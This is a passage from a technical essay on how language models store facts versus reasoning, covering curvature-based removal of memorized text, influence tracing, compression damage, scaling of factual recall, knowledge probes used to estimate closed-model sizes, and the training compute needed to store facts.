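If shared rules and isolated facts leave different traces in the parameters, it should be possible to remove one and keep most of the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. Like Hase and colleagues before them, they found memorized content hard to locate in one part of the network, so they looked at directions, which are particular combinations of changes to many parameters.

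The method uses the curvature of the loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce. Moving the parameters in a direction of high curvature raises the loss steeply. When many texts rely on the same direction, its curvature stays high even when averaged over a large sample of text. A direction that matters only for one memorized passage has high curvature for that passage and almost none for other texts, so its average curvature is close to zero. The method therefore removes these low-curvature directions to remove memorized text.

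The full curvature of a large network is too big to compute. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which works on one table of parameters W at a time and needs two statistics, collected here from about 20 million tokens. A summarizes the inputs that reach the table, and G summarizes the error signals that come back from its output. If G has principal directions u_i with strengths λ_i, and A has principal directions v_j with strengths μ_j, then W splits into components

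C_ij = u_i^T × W × v_j, each with curvature λ_i × μ_j.

The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together accounted for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They made this edit to two of the three feed-forward tables in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers whose training text is public. They had tried many combinations of layers and cut-offs to find one that suppressed recitation without damaging the model's general performance.

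| Task | What it needs | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| TriviaQA with the relevant Wikipedia page | Open-book answers | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| TriviaQA | Closed-book facts | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| PopQA | Closed-book facts | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| GSM8K | School word problems with calculation | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
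| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Historical quotations | Verbatim recall | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Memorized training passages | Verbatim recall | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |

TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison in the table because the format stays the same and only the source of the answer changes. The edited model lost 4 points when it was given the right page and 13 when it had to answer closed-book, from its parameters alone. It also lost less accuracy on common facts than on rare ones. Accuracy barely changed on questions such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on questions about the chief executives of companies.

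The logic results are less impressive than "106%" makes them sound, because the model was already weak at many of these tasks. On working out the order of seven objects from clues, it scored 33% before the edit and 30% after. On judging whether arguments are valid, it went from 54% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a 7-billion-parameter model's modest logical ability survives the edit, but not whether strong reasoning would. An exception was counting objects in a short description, which fell from 62% to 40% although it requires no knowledge of the world.

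The edit also doesn't measure how much of the network reasoning uses, because it changed only 3 of the 32 layers, and the 40% of the curvature it discarded is not 40% of the parameters. Merullo and colleagues raise the possibility of training smaller models that specialize in reasoning as a question for future work. They don't claim to have erased the memories, and they expect some would return with further training.

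### Tracing answers back to the training text

Ruis and colleagues studied the split between facts and reasoning through the training data. They found that similar reasoning questions share influential documents. This left open whether a model reasons by looking up answers it has seen, so they searched the most influential documents for those answers.

One study estimated how much the probability of a model's answer would change if a given training document counted for slightly more. It covered 5 million documents and two models, with 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the figures were 30% and zero.

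For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents with the answer to an intermediate step, but those documents had little influence. By contrast, documents explaining how to calculate the slope of a line were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. Documents from the question-and-answer network StackExchange appeared among the most influential about ten times as often as expected by chance.

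Ruis and colleagues mention an opposite explanation, that the models might depend on rare documents missing from the sample, which covers a small part of the training text. They think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, and I see little reason to disagree, since the influential documents were clearly relevant.

The method also treats attention as fixed, although some forms of reasoning may happen there, and it does not account for anything the models learned after pretraining.

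### What damage destroys first

Besides rounding a model's parameters, developers can shrink it by pruning, which sets many of them to zero. If facts and reasoning were separate, one might expect compression to damage one before the other, and researchers have reported both orders. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, trace much of the disagreement to scoring. Guessing alone yields 25% on four-option questions, so a model whose score falls from 65% to 45% has lost half of its score above chance. In nine of the 13 published rankings that they could recompute, the gap between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same answer format.

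In one experiment, researchers damaged eight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random, such as adding noise or deleting layers, and three were standard compression methods. Across 16 short-answer tasks, the same abilities failed first almost regardless of the type of damage. The models lost rare facts before common ones. The more often a country and its capital appeared together in a large sample of training text, the more damage a model could take before it lost that capital (a median correlation of 0.42). Frequency hardly mattered when the model only had to look up a code in its prompt (0.08). Knowledge as a whole was not especially fragile, though, and the capitals of well-known countries were among the last things the models lost.

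If random damage also removes rare facts first, the loss of rare facts after the Goodfire edit doesn't prove that the edit hit a separate store. A random edit of equal strength would be a useful control. Merullo and colleagues also found other evidence for a separate store: memorized passages activated the flat directions about 1.6 times as strongly as open-book science questions did.

Pruning badly damages long chains of reasoning. In Wang and Bagci's tests, multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning, and their predictable order did not hold for long answers. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, found that pruning harms reasoning models more than it harms models on typical language tasks. This is partly because pruning methods usually try to preserve how the model processes its input and neglect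 the long text it generates while reasoning. Pruning that also accounted for the generated reasoning worked much better.

Some damage still remains. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on the harder MATH-500 and 14 on AIME, a set of competition problems. It also used twice as many tokens as the original model on GSM8K. Rounding does less damage. The survey *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) cites work in which 8-bit rounding was nearly lossless for reasoning, as it was for the stored biographies, while 4-bit rounding hurt performance on complex tasks.

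These results are evidence against the idea that a trained model contains a small, intact reasoning core that pruning would expose. They are weaker evidence that reasoning needs many parameters, for two reasons. First, a long solution fails if any essential step fails, so a slight loss of reliability can look like a collapse of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time. Second, pruning removes parameters from a network that learned to use all of them, and a small network trained from the start might implement the same skill differently.

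### Arithmetic as the test case

In the Goodfire experiment, arithmetic broke more easily than closed-book facts, even though it seems like the purest example of a rule. The damage was narrow, as one GSM8K problem about the total number of sheep in three cities shows. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model set the problem up exactly as the original had and worked out 80 and 160 correctly, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on university-level mathematics questions fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at about 26%.

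Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why arithmetic looks flat in an average over ordinary text. The model may have memorized many individual sums, or it may calculate with a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. Earlier research supports both. Nikankin and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models add numbers using a form of trigonometry.

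The documents that Ruis and colleagues traced seem to be evidence for a rule, but their method scored whole solutions, including the words that lay out the steps. A model could learn the layout as a general procedure and still get 7 − 4 from something like a table. That would fit the sheep problem, where the model still had the right plan but got the sum wrong. Wang and Bagci found that every additional number made a sum more fragile in all 20 combinations of model and damage that they could test, which fits either a rule or a table.

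So facts and reasoning are partly separable. The split is clearest between recalling a rare fact and using a text the model has been given. It is less clear where a solution depends on exact calculation, and nobody has yet shown that it exists for long chains of reasoning.

However, a fragile skill may need few parameters. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and each sum is one of 179 values, so a complete table of the sums would take at most 7.5 bits per entry, or about 61,000 bits in total. At 2 bits per parameter, that is some 30,000 parameters, less than a thousandth of one percent of a 7-billion-parameter model. Even if models store basic arithmetic the way they store founding years, it uses almost none of the capacity that a compute cap would restrict.

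## How recall of real facts grows with model size

The storage experiments trained models on clean facts, each repeated many times. Web text is messier and repeats some facts only rarely, so researchers also test ordinary models with closed-book questions. Scores on these tests rise with the logarithm of a model's size, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding roughly the same number of points. Scores grow more slowly than storage capacity, which is directly proportional to size, because some facts appear in text far more often than others.

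### Early tests

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, introduced the term "closed-book question answering". They fine-tuned T5, a family of Google language models with up to about 11 billion parameters, on this task, and larger models did better. *Knowledge Prompts* (2022) reports that the smaller T5 models scored 17.4% on TriviaQA with about 60 million parameters, 22.7% with 220 million and 28.3% with 770 million. Each increase in size, by a factor of about three and a half, added between five and six points. The 11-billion-parameter model reached 51.0%, well above the trend in the smaller models, but it had extra training on Wikipedia that concentrated on the names of people, places and things.

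Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, linked recall to how often a fact appears in the training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Of 300 such documents they checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The count is therefore rough, but it still predicted the results well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000.

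Kandpal and colleagues tested whether rare questions are simply harder by looking at human answers to a second set of questions. People did best on the rare ones, but they could read the relevant passage, so the comparison shows only that rare questions aren't harder to understand. A retraining experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web text, then trained a second model on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models scored about the same on rare questions, because neither knew the answers.

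Larger models recalled rare facts better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Kandpal and colleagues extended this line and concluded that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human performance, though the paper's introduction gives 10^15. Neither figure is much use as a forecast, because even 10^15 is more than five thousand times the size of the largest model on the line.

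They also think collecting more text would not help much. Across the five collections of training text they compared, a question with few relevant documents in one usually had few in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

### Why the line is straight in the logarithm

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training text as following a steep power law, in which a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. In the simplest power law, the r-th most common fact appears 1/r times as often as the most common one, so the second appears half as often.

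Suppose there are M facts and a model stores the K most common. K grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as the laboratory experiments found. If people ask about facts in proportion to how often they come up, the share of questions that the model can answer is

(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/M), or about (ln K + 0.58) / (ln M + 0.58).

If there are a billion facts, a model that stores a million of them answers 68% of the questions, one that stores ten million answers 78%, and one that stores a hundred million answers 89%. Each tenfold increase adds about 11 points, although the first takes 9 million additional facts and the second takes 90 million.

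The result depends on how the examiner picks the questions. If the questions came evenly from all billion facts, the same three models would score 0.1%, 1% and 10%, in direct proportion to their size. A power law steeper or shallower than 1/r would also bend the line. Under a power law, the share of all mentions that goes to facts above a frequency cutoff grows logarithmically, while the number of those facts grows much faster. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* contains a shorter version of the argument in which the number of facts grows logarithmically, which isn't quite right.

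### A ladder of 1,400 questions

Bojie Li of the company Pine AI, who is not the Li of Allen-Zhu and Li, built the probes to measure how much a model knows, from famous facts to very obscure ones. He tried to choose questions whose answers can't be worked out from other facts. Of these, 557 came from Wikidata, many of them about founding years. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for that person's research field, plus one paper, system, employer or co-author as proof. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 401 more, and Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier versions of the test. About 82% of GPT-5's candidate questions landed in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty Li asked for.

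Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 each, using six landmark models of increasing size: Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 32 and 235 billion, Kimi K2.5 with a trillion, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google has not published. Tier 4, for example, holds the questions that the fourth landmark answered correctly and the third did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six could answer. Li discarded about 15% of the candidates because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually meant the question was ambiguous.

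The table shows how four models scored, with one sample question from each tier.

| Tier | Sample question | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | DeepSeek V3 (671B) | GPT-5.5 (size unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 97% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 96% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 51% | 64% | 96% | 99% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 26% | 36% | 89% | 96% |
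| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 3% | 15% | 64% | 95% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 1% | 6% | 23% | 67% |
| 7 | Country where Tadekho Hill is located | 1% | 8% | 10% | 20% |
| All | Average of the seven tiers | 39.2% | 46.5% | 68.8% | 82.6% |

Another language model grades the answers. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. An answer that gives a researcher's field correctly but offers no proof earns half a point. The tested model's accuracy A is the average of its seven tier scores.

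Li then fitted a line to 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. They come from 19 developers and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N as the total number of parameters in billions, the line is

A = 0.159 × log10(N) + 0.242

with an R² of 0.910. Ten times as many parameters add 15.9 points. For a model with 8 billion parameters the line predicts 38.6%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2%.

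No single tier's score rises this steadily. Tier 4 gains about 30 points per tenfold increase in size, while tier 1 gains 7 because nearly every model already knows those answers, and tier 7 gains 2. Li gets a straight line by averaging seven curves that rise at different sizes. He chose landmarks at widely spaced sizes and weighted every tier equally, so the test would produce something close to a straight line for almost any distribution of facts on the web. However, this design doesn't guarantee that models from 19 developers fall on the same line, and Kandpal and colleagues found a straight line without using such tiers.

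The tiers also reflect gaps in what particular models know. The four smallest landmarks are all Qwen models from Alibaba. The year of the Battle of Hastings is well known, but it probably counts as tier 3 because a small Qwen model missed it.

In the table, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.5 are almost equal on the two easiest tiers. They differ almost entirely on facts that few people would ask about, so a rule limiting model size would mostly remove knowledge of such facts.

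### Which facts a model picks up

The probes also show that a famous subject does not make every fact about it easy to recall. Li measured each subject's prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. For subjects with 16 or more editions, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time. For subjects with five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but few of them mention the year it opened.

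Founding years of journals were about 20 points easier to recall than the journals' prominence would predict, and founding years of towns were about 31 points harder. Li suggests that publication dates appear throughout the bibliographies that cite a journal, while a town's founding year usually appears in the history section of a single article. English Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.77 with recall on a subset of 78 questions, compared with 0.50 for the number of language editions on the full set of Wikidata questions. This fits the idea that the volume of text matters more than fame, though nobody has counted the mentions directly.

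### Secret sizes and a disputed score

The line also works in reverse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models, but anyone can put questions to them, and

N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

converts a score into a size. GPT-5.5's score of 82.6% gives about 4.7 trillion parameters.

Converting a score to a size magnifies errors, because a difference of five points in the score doubles or halves the estimated size. Li tested this method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the other 92. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 14% were off by more than a factor of three. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. The true uncertainty is larger, because Li had models of only two sizes above a trillion parameters to fit the line to.

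The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside readers reran Li's code and found that much of that figure came from the scoring, which subtracted a full point for each wrong answer. According to the paper, a model's score on a tier could fall below zero, but the code set every negative tier score to zero.

Suppose a small model is asked 200 hard questions, answers 10 correctly and 150 incorrectly, and refuses the other 40. Its score on that tier should be (10 − 150) / 200, or −70%, but the code would record 0%. Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so this floor of zero raised their scores the most. That flattened the fitted line, so the same high score gave a larger size estimate.

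The readers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers shared the name in the question. After they corrected both faults, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. They warned against relying on that figure too, arguing that the method is too sensitive to such choices.

Li accepted the criticism and said that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. The scores and fitted line above come from his revised version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which credits the two readers. The revision no longer penalises wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and the floor has no effect. It also leaves out 89 questions that an automatic check found faulty.

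The revision shows how much the size estimates depend on the scoring. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.9 trillion parameters with the floor and 1.5 trillion without it. With the floor, raising the penalty from zero to two points increases the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, but lowers the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. The line fits the open models about equally well at each of these penalties, so the fit doesn't show which scoring is right for the closed models. The size estimates for closed models are therefore little better than guesses, though the line through the open models holds up.

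### Refusals and lucky guesses

Refusals score zero, so a model that often declines to answer can score like a much smaller one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has a publicly known size of 1.6 trillion parameters and uses the same parameters in its ordinary and reasoning modes. It scored 60.1% in its ordinary mode, which corresponds to 181 billion parameters, and 77.3% when it reasoned before answering, which corresponds to 2.2 trillion. On tier 5, it declined to answer about 64% of the questions in ordinary mode and about 4% in reasoning mode. Reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, so most of this gap probably comes from refusals.

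This method can't separate caution from ignorance when a developer keeps the model's size secret. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On tier 5, the newer model refused 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. Li thinks, plausibly, that most of the gap is due to a difference in refusal policy, but he concedes that the older model's answers don't prove that the newer one still knows those facts.

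Guessing, by contrast, raises scores. SmolLM2, with only 362 million parameters, scored 18% on tier 7, the hardest tier, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5 and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small model almost never refuses, so it gets credit for every lucky guess, and half points for naming a likely research field may also raise its score. Scores on this tier are therefore a poor measure of knowledge.

For the same reason, rankings of models by hallucination rate (how often they answer wrongly with confidence) are a poor guide to how much the models store. When GPT-4.1 failed to give a correct answer on tiers 5 to 7, it gave a wrong one 98% to 99% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the small versions of GPT-5. The main change between these OpenAI models was how readily they decline to answer instead of guessing.

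### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model such as Trinity Large takes far less compute to train than a dense model of the same size. The lower compute requirement lets a model learn more facts for the same compute only if the inactive parameters store facts. Li's results suggest they do. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better (R² = 0.67) than active parameters did (R² = 0.41).

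The two outside readers pointed out that this comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² almost automatically. The typical error in predicting a model's size was only about 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

The level of the scores is better evidence. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, scored 64.7%. Li's line predicts 65.5% for a model with 397 billion parameters and 43.8% for one with 17 billion. On average, mixture-of-experts models scored two to four points higher than dense models with the same total number of parameters.

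Individual models differ widely, though. Qwen3-235B-A22B, with 235 billion parameters in total, scored like a model of 83 billion, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with 80 billion in total, scored like one of about 6 billion. Developers can easily build a model with more capacity than its training fills.

### Does recall improve without growth?

According to the Densing Law, the capability of language models per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Capability per parameter here means the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score, divided by the given model's actual number of parameters. If the law also applied to facts, a small new model would soon recall as many facts as a large old one, and limiting a model's size would do little to limit how many facts it could recall.

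Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by adding the release date to the fit:

A = b0 + b1 × log10(N) + b2 × months

The coefficient b2 is the monthly gain at a fixed size. In this group of models, a tenfold increase in size raised scores by 14.9 points, so a doubling raised them by about 4.5. If density doubled every 3.5 months, scores would rise by 1.28 points a month at a fixed size. The measured b2 was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Newer models score higher on average because they are larger.

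Li also ran the same test on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it asks | Open models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in many subjects | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |
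| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Facts from famous to obscure | 93 | 0.09 points |

At 1.99 points a month, a model of unchanged size would gain about 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year. Some of that may come from developers training towards a well-known test, since they also report the scores, but the contrast with the factual tests is still large. SimpleQA, the only purely factual benchmark in the comparison that Li did not build, agrees with his result. However, ten models are weak evidence for a trend, and their developers reported those scores too.

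The flat trend is the part of the work that has held up best. The two outside readers repeated the test with adjustments for each developer and model family, with and without the scoring floor, and the monthly gain always stayed within 0.4 points of zero. They objected only to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, which its proponents never meant to cover the recall of rare facts.

Li attributes the flat trend to a storage limit. He divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures and those that handle language, and argues that better training can shrink only the last two groups. The data don't require this division, and they don't show that the models have reached such a limit. GLM-4 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B are both dense 32-billion-parameter models, but they scored 50.6% and 41.5%, a gap that corresponds to almost a fourfold difference in size.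 OLMo, at least, probably could have stored more facts. The trend shows that developers did not get better at storing facts in a given number of parameters over these three years, perhaps because few of them were trying. The evidence for a ceiling comes from the laboratory measurements of bits per parameter.

When Li measures size by active parameters instead, recall improves by 0.84 points a month, about two-thirds of what the Densing Law would predict. He treats this as an artefact, because newer models are more often mixtures of experts, whose inactive parameters also hold facts. For a rule that counts FLOP, however, the improvement is real, because a developer can now get more recall from a network that takes the same compute to train on each token. Total training compute also depends on how many tokens the model needs to see to learn the facts.

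## What it costs in compute to store facts

The formula C = 6 × N × D relates the parameter counts in the storage experiments to a compute cap in FLOP. C is training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Storing more facts raises both N and D, because the network needs room for each fact and the training text has to state it many times.

### Twice the facts, four times the compute

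Suppose a developer wants a dense model to hold F facts of b bits each. One statement of a fact takes t tokens, training shows each fact E times, and the trained model holds c bits per parameter. Then

N = F × b / c

D = F × t × E

C = 6 × N × D = (6 × b × t × E / c) × F²

Compute grows with the square of the number of facts, because the network's size N and the amount of training text D are both proportional to that number. Doubling the facts doubles both, so training takes four times as much compute.

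The following example is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes a billion facts of 10 bits each, slightly more than a founding year requires, and 20 tokens for each statement of a fact. The two columns use the capacities that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 1,000 and 100 exposures.

| | 1,000 exposures, 2 bits per parameter | 100 exposures, 1 bit per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5 billion | 10 billion |
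| Training tokens | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^12 |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 |

The second model is twice as large but needs only a fifth of the compute, so a developer with limited compute is better off building a larger model and showing it each fact less often. This works only up to a point, because the models that Lu and colleagues trained on company data could hardly recall any set of facts reliably after fewer than about 35 passes.

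The 20-token assumption roughly matches a real experiment. For their run on 10 million people, Allen-Zhu and Li trained on batches of 1,536 windows of 512 tokens for about a million steps. That is about 79 tokens per biography, or 0.65 bits per token, compared with 0.5 in the example. By the formula, the run used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and it took 8.5 days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips. The billion facts in the first column need about 500 times as much compute, which would take the same chips more than eleven years.

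The compute needed grows with the square of the number of facts. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 63 times as much compute as the first column requires, but a dense model trained with that much compute could store only eight times as many facts. At the second column's lower rate, storing the 15 billion triples in Wikidata would take about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Lu and colleagues' much more pessimistic estimate of a trillion parameters and 100 passes would require 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per triple.

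The example also leaves out the bits a model needs to store which of the possible facts it has learned, in addition to their values. Wang and colleagues estimate that this takes about log2 of the number of ways to choose the M learned facts from N possible ones, in bits. If the model has learned one possible fact in ten, that is 4.7 bits per learned fact, which would raise the compute in the example by almost half. The model needs fewer of these bits when several facts share a subject, because it needs to store the subject's name only once.

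### Experts that most tokens skip

The square law assumes that every parameter works on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model only the active ones do.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether parameters that are inactive for a given token still store facts. They replaced each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 with 32 small experts and sent each token to one of them. If d is the width of the network, each layer has 4d² attention parameters and 64d² expert parameters. A token uses all the attention parameters but only 2d² of the expert parameters, or 8.8% of the total. Capacity per parameter was only 1.3 times lower than in a dense model after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and 1.5 times lower after 100.

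In the first column of the example, the sparse network would need 6.5 billion parameters instead of 5 billion, but only 570 million would be active on each token. Compute falls by a factor of almost nine, from 6 × 10^23 to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. In the second column it falls by a factor of about 7.6. These experiments used small models and clean data, but *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests the same pattern holds for real models.

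This saving in compute requires more memory hardware. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that adding experts takes almost no extra compute as long as the active part of the model stays the same size, but each expert takes up memory. The computer can't leave the unused experts on a disk, because different tokens need different experts. With 32 experts and one active per token, a batch of 100 tokens will use about 96% of the experts on average, according to the formula in *Inference economics of language models* (2025).

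Sparse models may also handle repetition worse. According to *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), mixtures of experts overfit repeated data more than dense models do, fitting the exact training text at the expense of new text. The paper's experiments use networks with 82 million to 1 billion active parameters and up to nine times as many in total. If a sparse model memorizes a particular wording sooner, the developer may have to vary the wording more to keep the facts usable.

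Keeping the active share of parameters fixed reduces the compute in the example, but compute still grows with the square of the number of facts, because the active part grows with them. Compute grows in direct proportion to the number of facts only if the active part stays the same size while the storage grows. For ten billion facts at 1,000 exposures, a dense model needs 50 billion parameters and 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A model with 4 billion active parameters and enough inactive storage would need about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twelfth as much, and the gap widens as the number of facts grows.

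### Lookup tables inside the network

Several research groups have built networks that do their computing in a part of fixed size and store extra parameters in a large table. For each token, the network reads only a few rows of the table, and training updates only those rows. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) tried this in a language model.

Meta's version replaces up to three of the network's feed-forward layers with lookups. The network turns its representation of the current token into a query, finds the keys that match the query best, and adds up the values stored with them. To avoid comparing the query with a million keys, it splits the query in half and compares each half with its own list of 1,024 half-keys. Every pair of half-keys points to one entry, so the two lists cover 1,048,576 entries.

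In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) attached tables of increasing size to a network of 1.3 billion parameters and trained each version on a trillion tokens. They compared these models with Meta's older Llama 2 7B, which was trained with about ten times as much compute and on twice as many tokens. Both tests in the table below are closed-book.

| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
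|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B network, no table | 1.3 billion | 32.6 | 7.8 |
| With 1 million entries | 3.4 billion | 42.9 | 13.7 |
| With 4 million entries | 9.8 billion | 51.2 | 14.4 |
| With 16 million entries | 35.6 billion | 58.7 | 20.1 |
| With 64 million entries | 138.7 billion | 62.1 | 20.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 64.0 | 25.1 |

The largest table almost doubled the TriviaQA score with hardly any extra arithmetic, but the model needed about 20 times as many parameters as Llama 2 7B and still scored slightly lower. At 16 bits each, those parameters fill 277 gigabytes, and training needs more memory to store running statistics for every parameter. Lookup speed depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and Berges and colleagues had to write their own code to get close to the hardware limit. They expect that such layers will need a lot more engineering to be fast enough for production.

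DeepSeek's version, Engram, needs no search. It runs the last two or three tokens of the text through hash functions, which are fixed formulas that convert the tokens into row numbers in a table (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). The network fetches those rows, and a gate controls how much of their content it adds, depending on the context. Since the row numbers depend only on the text, the system can fetch the rows early and keep the table in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper than GPU memory. An 8-billion-parameter network ran only 2.8% slower with a 100-billion-parameter table stored this way.

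Cheng and colleagues trained four models on the same 262 billion tokens. All four have 3.8 billion active parameters, so training each one took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

| Model | Total parameters | Table parameters | TriviaQA | PopQA | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.1 billion | none | 33.0 | 15.1 | 35.5 | 42.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.7 billion | none | 48.8 | 19.2 | 58.4 | 50.9 |
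| Mixture of experts with table | 26.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 50.7 | 19.4 | 60.6 | 55.9 |
| Mixture of experts with larger table | 39.5 billion | 18.5 billion | 51.8 | 21.2 | 62.6 | 57.5 |

Most of the gain in factual recall comes from the experts; the table adds little to recall and more to reasoning. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary network spends its first layers working out that a string such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. The table can supply that at once, which leaves more layers for everything else. By one measure of similarity, the fifth layer of the model with a table resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without one.

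The table still holds a large share of the facts. When the researchers switched it off after training, the model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score, but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the answer. The test somewhat exaggerates the table's importance, because the model had learned to rely on the table. Even so, it suggests the same divide between closed-book and open-book questions that Merullo and colleagues found when they edited a network's parameters.

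The hash works less well for rare facts. It uses only the last few tokens, so the key for Lawrence Heritage State Park would be something like "Heritage State Park", and the names of other Massachusetts parks end the same way. The network has to distinguish them by other means. This is less of a problem for famous people and places with short, distinctive names.

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) at Apple describe a system that selects stored parameters by topic. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by similarity, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this twice more. Each group can have its own block of parameters. For each question, the system finds the groups the question belongs to and adds their blocks to a small network that is always active.

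In one experiment, the small network had 160 million parameters and the bank of blocks had 4.6 billion, about 18 million of which were used for each question. The average score on knowledge-heavy tests rose from 34.1% to 40.3%, roughly the 40.9% of an ordinary network with 410 million parameters. The gain was larger for the atomic numbers of the two dozen chemical elements that appear least often in the training text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% of these right on its own and 83% with blocks from a bank of 21 billion parameters.

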